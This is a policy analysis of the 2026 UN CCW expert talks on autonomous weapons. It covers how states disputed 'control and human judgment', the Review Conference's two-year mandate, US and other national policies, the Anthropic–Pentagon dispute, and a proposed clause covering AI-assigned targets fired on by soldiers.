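In the last week of the experts' talks, which ended on 4 September 2026, the chair changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". The debate appears in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript that the UN does not treat as an official record.

Israel welcomed the change. Its delegate said the old phrase could suggest that people must keep controlling a weapon while it operates, whereas they might exercise judgement earlier, when designing it, setting it up or deciding to activate it. Britain also supported the new order, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a weapon may need. For example, software might stop a drone at a boundary. Britain's priority is that people make the legal judgements behind such controls.

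Pakistan objected that if the text attached "human" only to "judgment," a reader might conclude that a machine can control itself. Its delegate pointed out that people set the boundary, the time limit and the target profile. Human Rights Watch had similarly recommended that the text attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control."

States disagreed more about what people must be able to do after the weapon starts. The chair's proposal let people exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the expected effects that the attack would be lawful. Norway replied that a decision before activation is not always enough, because the duty to take constant care of civilians requires a fresh assessment when circumstances change. The officer who approved the attack can act on a new assessment only if he can still reach the weapon.

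Ireland therefore proposed that people should remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore thought this impossible for air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Norway replied that the proposal did not require constant control, only that someone be able to apply a judgement to the weapon whenever the law called for one.

The ICRC took a position between these. It said the law of war requires humans to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. This distinction works for a missile aimed at a warship, since the crew can predict fairly well what it will hit. It is much harder to apply to a weapon that searches a town for hours.

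### What the experts adopted

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, and UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it among the meeting's documents. The following week, the chair described its contents to a meeting preparing the treaty's five-yearly review, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report characterises these weapons and requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the international law of armed conflict. It also covers risk reduction and accountability.

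According to the United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record before the adoption that the group understood the characterisation to depend on what a system can do, not on its designers' purpose or its main function. On that reading, a C-RAM gun that could complete an engagement alone might fit the characterisation even if a crew member always controlled the firing.

The characterisation excludes weapons that people send against a specific target or a "specific group of targets". The chair's example of such a group was a particular formation that the attackers had identified themselves. If the attackers specify only a category, such as enemy tanks, and the weapon selects which ones to hit, the characterisation still covers it.

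According to another United Nations transcript, Ireland had called an earlier version of this exception a loophole. The longer a weapon operates, the less reliable the original human assessment becomes. Suppose an officer sends a drone to attack a column of trucks, and the drone finds them two hours later. By then the crews may have surrendered, or civilians fleeing the fighting may have climbed aboard. Brazil suggested tying the exception to the time and circumstances of the attack.

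The December draft included a paragraph under which states were to refrain from manufacturing or acquiring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. To reach consensus, the chair removed that paragraph on 3 September, as a further United Nations transcript shows. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and the chair thought "should" might weaken existing duties.

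The report lost other provisions before it was adopted. France said the final text still lacked, among other things, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission and reviews of modified weapons. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute to a text three years in the making. These losses matter more than the order of two nouns, because a rule that a machine may not change its own mission, for example, would have given people something definite to check.

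### What the text does not require

Türkiye made its consent conditional on several understandings, which its delegate read out a few hours before the adoption. Türkiye understood the report to create no new legal obligations, and its references to control and human judgment to set no standard beyond the existing law of war. It also understood that these references do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye added that the draft's limit on changes to the mission did not rule out autonomous functions that a human had authorised beforehand, including navigation and self-protection.

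One state's statement does not determine what the other 127 agreed to, but others had said much the same during the week. Canada did not regard the practical measures as obligations that must all be met together, and Israel called them tools that might help in particular circumstances. The ICRC disagreed, saying that all the measures were necessary, even if their details varied from case to case, and that they were already ordinary military practice.

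The states agreed that humans have a role, but not on what a commander must do in practice. If a commander sets no time limit for a weapon, the ICRC would say he has omitted something essential, while Israel could answer that he chose other means of control.

### Why some states want a treaty and others do not

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also warns that police forces and armed groups might acquire them.

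For other targets, the ICRC would allow only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon detects it. A warship's status is much less likely to change. Earlier drafts contained this restriction, but the draft that went into the final session did not.

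Stop Killer Robots (2026) argues that accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control over the weapon. In August, the campaign counted more than 70 states, including 66 parties to the convention, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Austria wanted negotiations because separate national interpretations could undermine the law, and because it thought another round of discussion would not settle the remaining disputes.

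Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions on autonomous weapons. Its delegate said that existing law applies fully to them, that states should choose their own forms of human control, and that the weapons could reduce harm in war. The UN General Assembly gave the last point some support in its resolution 80/57 on autonomous weapons, where it recognised that new technologies might help to protect civilians in certain circumstances.

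Israel also considers existing law sufficient. Varella (2025) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* that American delegates objected in May 2025 to "human judgment and control" as a new term that the law of war did not require. In September 2026 the United States praised the experts' report but wanted more work, possibly in specialist subgroups, on how existing rules apply. It also wanted voluntary exchanges about national practice.

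These governments are right that the law of war already forbids attacking civilians with any weapon. The law gives less guidance on how long a machine may search for targets before someone checks that the facts have not changed. If each army set its own limit, the least cautious one could push its rivals to allow longer searches too.

The treaty's supporters could negotiate outside the convention, as other states did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, but the main producers might not join. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, warned that moving the talks elsewhere could deepen divisions. But the mine ban reduced the use of mines well beyond its members for many years, so a treaty without the largest military powers could still be useful.

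### Two more years

The Review Conference met in November 2026 and gave the experts two years to develop an instrument. They are also to recommend what legal force it should have, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to A News. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

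Reuters (2026) reports in *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules on a short timetable, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The ICRC pointed to the 163 states that backed a General Assembly committee's call in October to negotiate an instrument. The two figures are not directly comparable, because an instrument need not be binding.

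Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". Both descriptions are fair, because the experts' task is now to write an instrument instead of a list of elements, but any government can still insist in 2028 that the instrument be voluntary.

### American policy

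The United States' reluctance to accept a fixed standard in Geneva matches its own policy. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires "appropriate" human judgement, and American officials have described the word "appropriate" as deliberately flexible. A commander may exercise that judgement when deciding to deploy a weapon and need not approve each target. Senior officials must normally approve a new autonomous weapon before the military develops it and again before it enters service.

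In June 2026, the president issued a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update its autonomy policy within 90 days. The order came two months after the targeting doctrine that foresees AI acting under human monitoring. The deadline fell in September at the latest, and it is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon met it. The Pentagon could tighten or loosen the rule on human judgement without a vote in Congress, because the rule is departmental policy and not a statute.

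### Anthropic and the Pentagon

This flexibility affects suppliers. Earlier that year, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, explained the refusal in a public statement on 26 February 2026. He wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to select and engage targets with no human in the loop. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable.

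The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. The Pentagon and Anthropic were therefore arguing less about an actual weapon than about who may set the limit. The Pentagon could reasonably say that elected governments should decide how to fight. Anthropic could reply that it knew its product's faults, and that American law did not contain the limit the company wanted.

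On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In the first rulings, a federal judge in California blocked the measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation.

OpenAI, a rival developer, reached an agreement with the Pentagon that same night. It published a clause that bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Such a clause can be no stricter than the policy, so a requirement that the Pentagon drops may also lapse under the contract.

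Neither company's limit would clearly stop an AI from directing soldiers. Amodei's statement concerned weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely, but a soldier who fires on a model's instructions is still in the loop.

### Britain and China

The British Ministry of Defence said in 2022 that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. It promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. Like the American phrase, this wording allows the human involvement to come well before the weapon fires. Britain wants the talks to continue under the convention, but in September it did not ask for a binding treaty.

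China told the same forum in 2022 that states should ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined as those that are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout their mission, cannot be stopped, attack indiscriminately and can evolve beyond what people expect. A weapon must have all five features to meet the definition. One with an off switch would not, so China could support a ban while developing nearly any autonomous weapon an army would want. In September 2026, China welcomed the experts' report and asked for a next mandate that everyone could accept.

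### Testing the texts on a soldier

Suppose a central AI finds a man, classifies him as an enemy and marks him in a soldier's headset. The soldier cannot see what the man is doing, and no officer has approved the target, but she shoots because of the mark.

A government could deny that the soldier's headset and rifle form a weapon system, especially if no cable or signal connects them. If the headset feeds its mark into the rifle's sight, they are probably a "functionally integrated combination". But they would still fall outside the characterisation, because the equipment cannot engage anyone until she intervenes in the execution of the task by pulling the trigger.

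By pulling the trigger, the private satisfies the text's wording even though no human has judged whether the man is a lawful target. If the army connected the same AI to a rifle on a robot, the system would be an autonomous weapon. When a private holds the rifle, the text does not cover the arrangement, so its requirement of control and human judgment does not apply. The ordinary law of war still applies to her, her commanders and the state, but no rule on autonomy requires anyone to check the AI's choice.

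The American directive has the same gap. Sari (2026) notes that it defines an operator as a "person who operates a platform or weapon system", so a human must make the assessment it reserves for the operator. But a soldier with a rifle meets that definition. The directive's general requirement for appropriate human judgement might help, but it applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, and the Pentagon could class the headset as neither.

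The result is different if electrodes bend the soldier's finger, because the software, the electrodes and the rifle can then together select and engage a target without her deciding anything. "Intervention" normally means something a person does, so the better reading is that this system counts as an autonomous weapon. But the December draft does not define the word, and a government might answer that a human being held the weapon and fired it.

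Because the chair emphasizes capability, a suit that could fire by itself when its wearer passed out would count even while she was awake and doing all the shooting. A rescue suit with no connection to a weapon would not count, because it cannot engage anyone.

An implant that fires a weapon when a soldier's brain reacts to a picture is harder to classify. It needs a signal from her for every shot, so it cannot engage a target without her. But if the signal comes before she is aware of the target, she has contributed to the attack without deciding on it. It is unclear from the wording whether that counts as an intervention.

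Even where the texts cover a suit, indirect control might be enough. If a general authorised the suit in the morning to shoot armed men within a certain valley, and judged the likely effects lawful, some governments would accept that as human judgment and control, although the soldier inside had no say. Türkiye's understanding about self-protection could also cover a suit that shot back to defend an unconscious wearer.

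### A clause to close the gap

The experts could add the following to the characterisation:

> A human being intervenes in an engagement only by deciding, with the information and time needed to refuse, that force may be used against the target. A movement that a machine causes in a person's body is not an intervention, and neither is a signal that a machine takes from a person's brain before that decision. A system may fall under this characterisation even if a person carries the weapon or pulls its trigger.

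Under this clause, the soldier with the headset would be using an autonomous weapon unless she or someone else had really judged the target. It would be enough for an officer to have examined and approved the target, even if the soldier could not see the man herself. Ordinary artillery would not count as an autonomous weapon, because an officer has decided to attack the target, even though the gunners may know nothing about it.

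The main objection to this clause is that nobody could classify a weapon by examining it. The same headset and rifle would be an ordinary weapon in an open field, where the soldier had time to look, and an autonomous one in a doorway, where she had two seconds. A lawyer reviewing the equipment before the army bought it could not know which situation would arise. The chair based the characterisation on capability, which reviewers can test, but this clause would make it depend again on what somebody knew and thought. Israel would probably also object, as it did to the chair's wording in September, that the clause requires a human determination for each use.

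The sentences on bodily movement and brain signals largely avoid this problem. An engineer can test whether electrodes can close a finger on a trigger, or whether an implant fires before its user could have decided. States could adopt only those two sentences and cover headsets with a separate rule requiring a named person to approve each target an AI assigns to a soldier. An army that bought the AI because its officers were too slow would have little reason to accept that rule.
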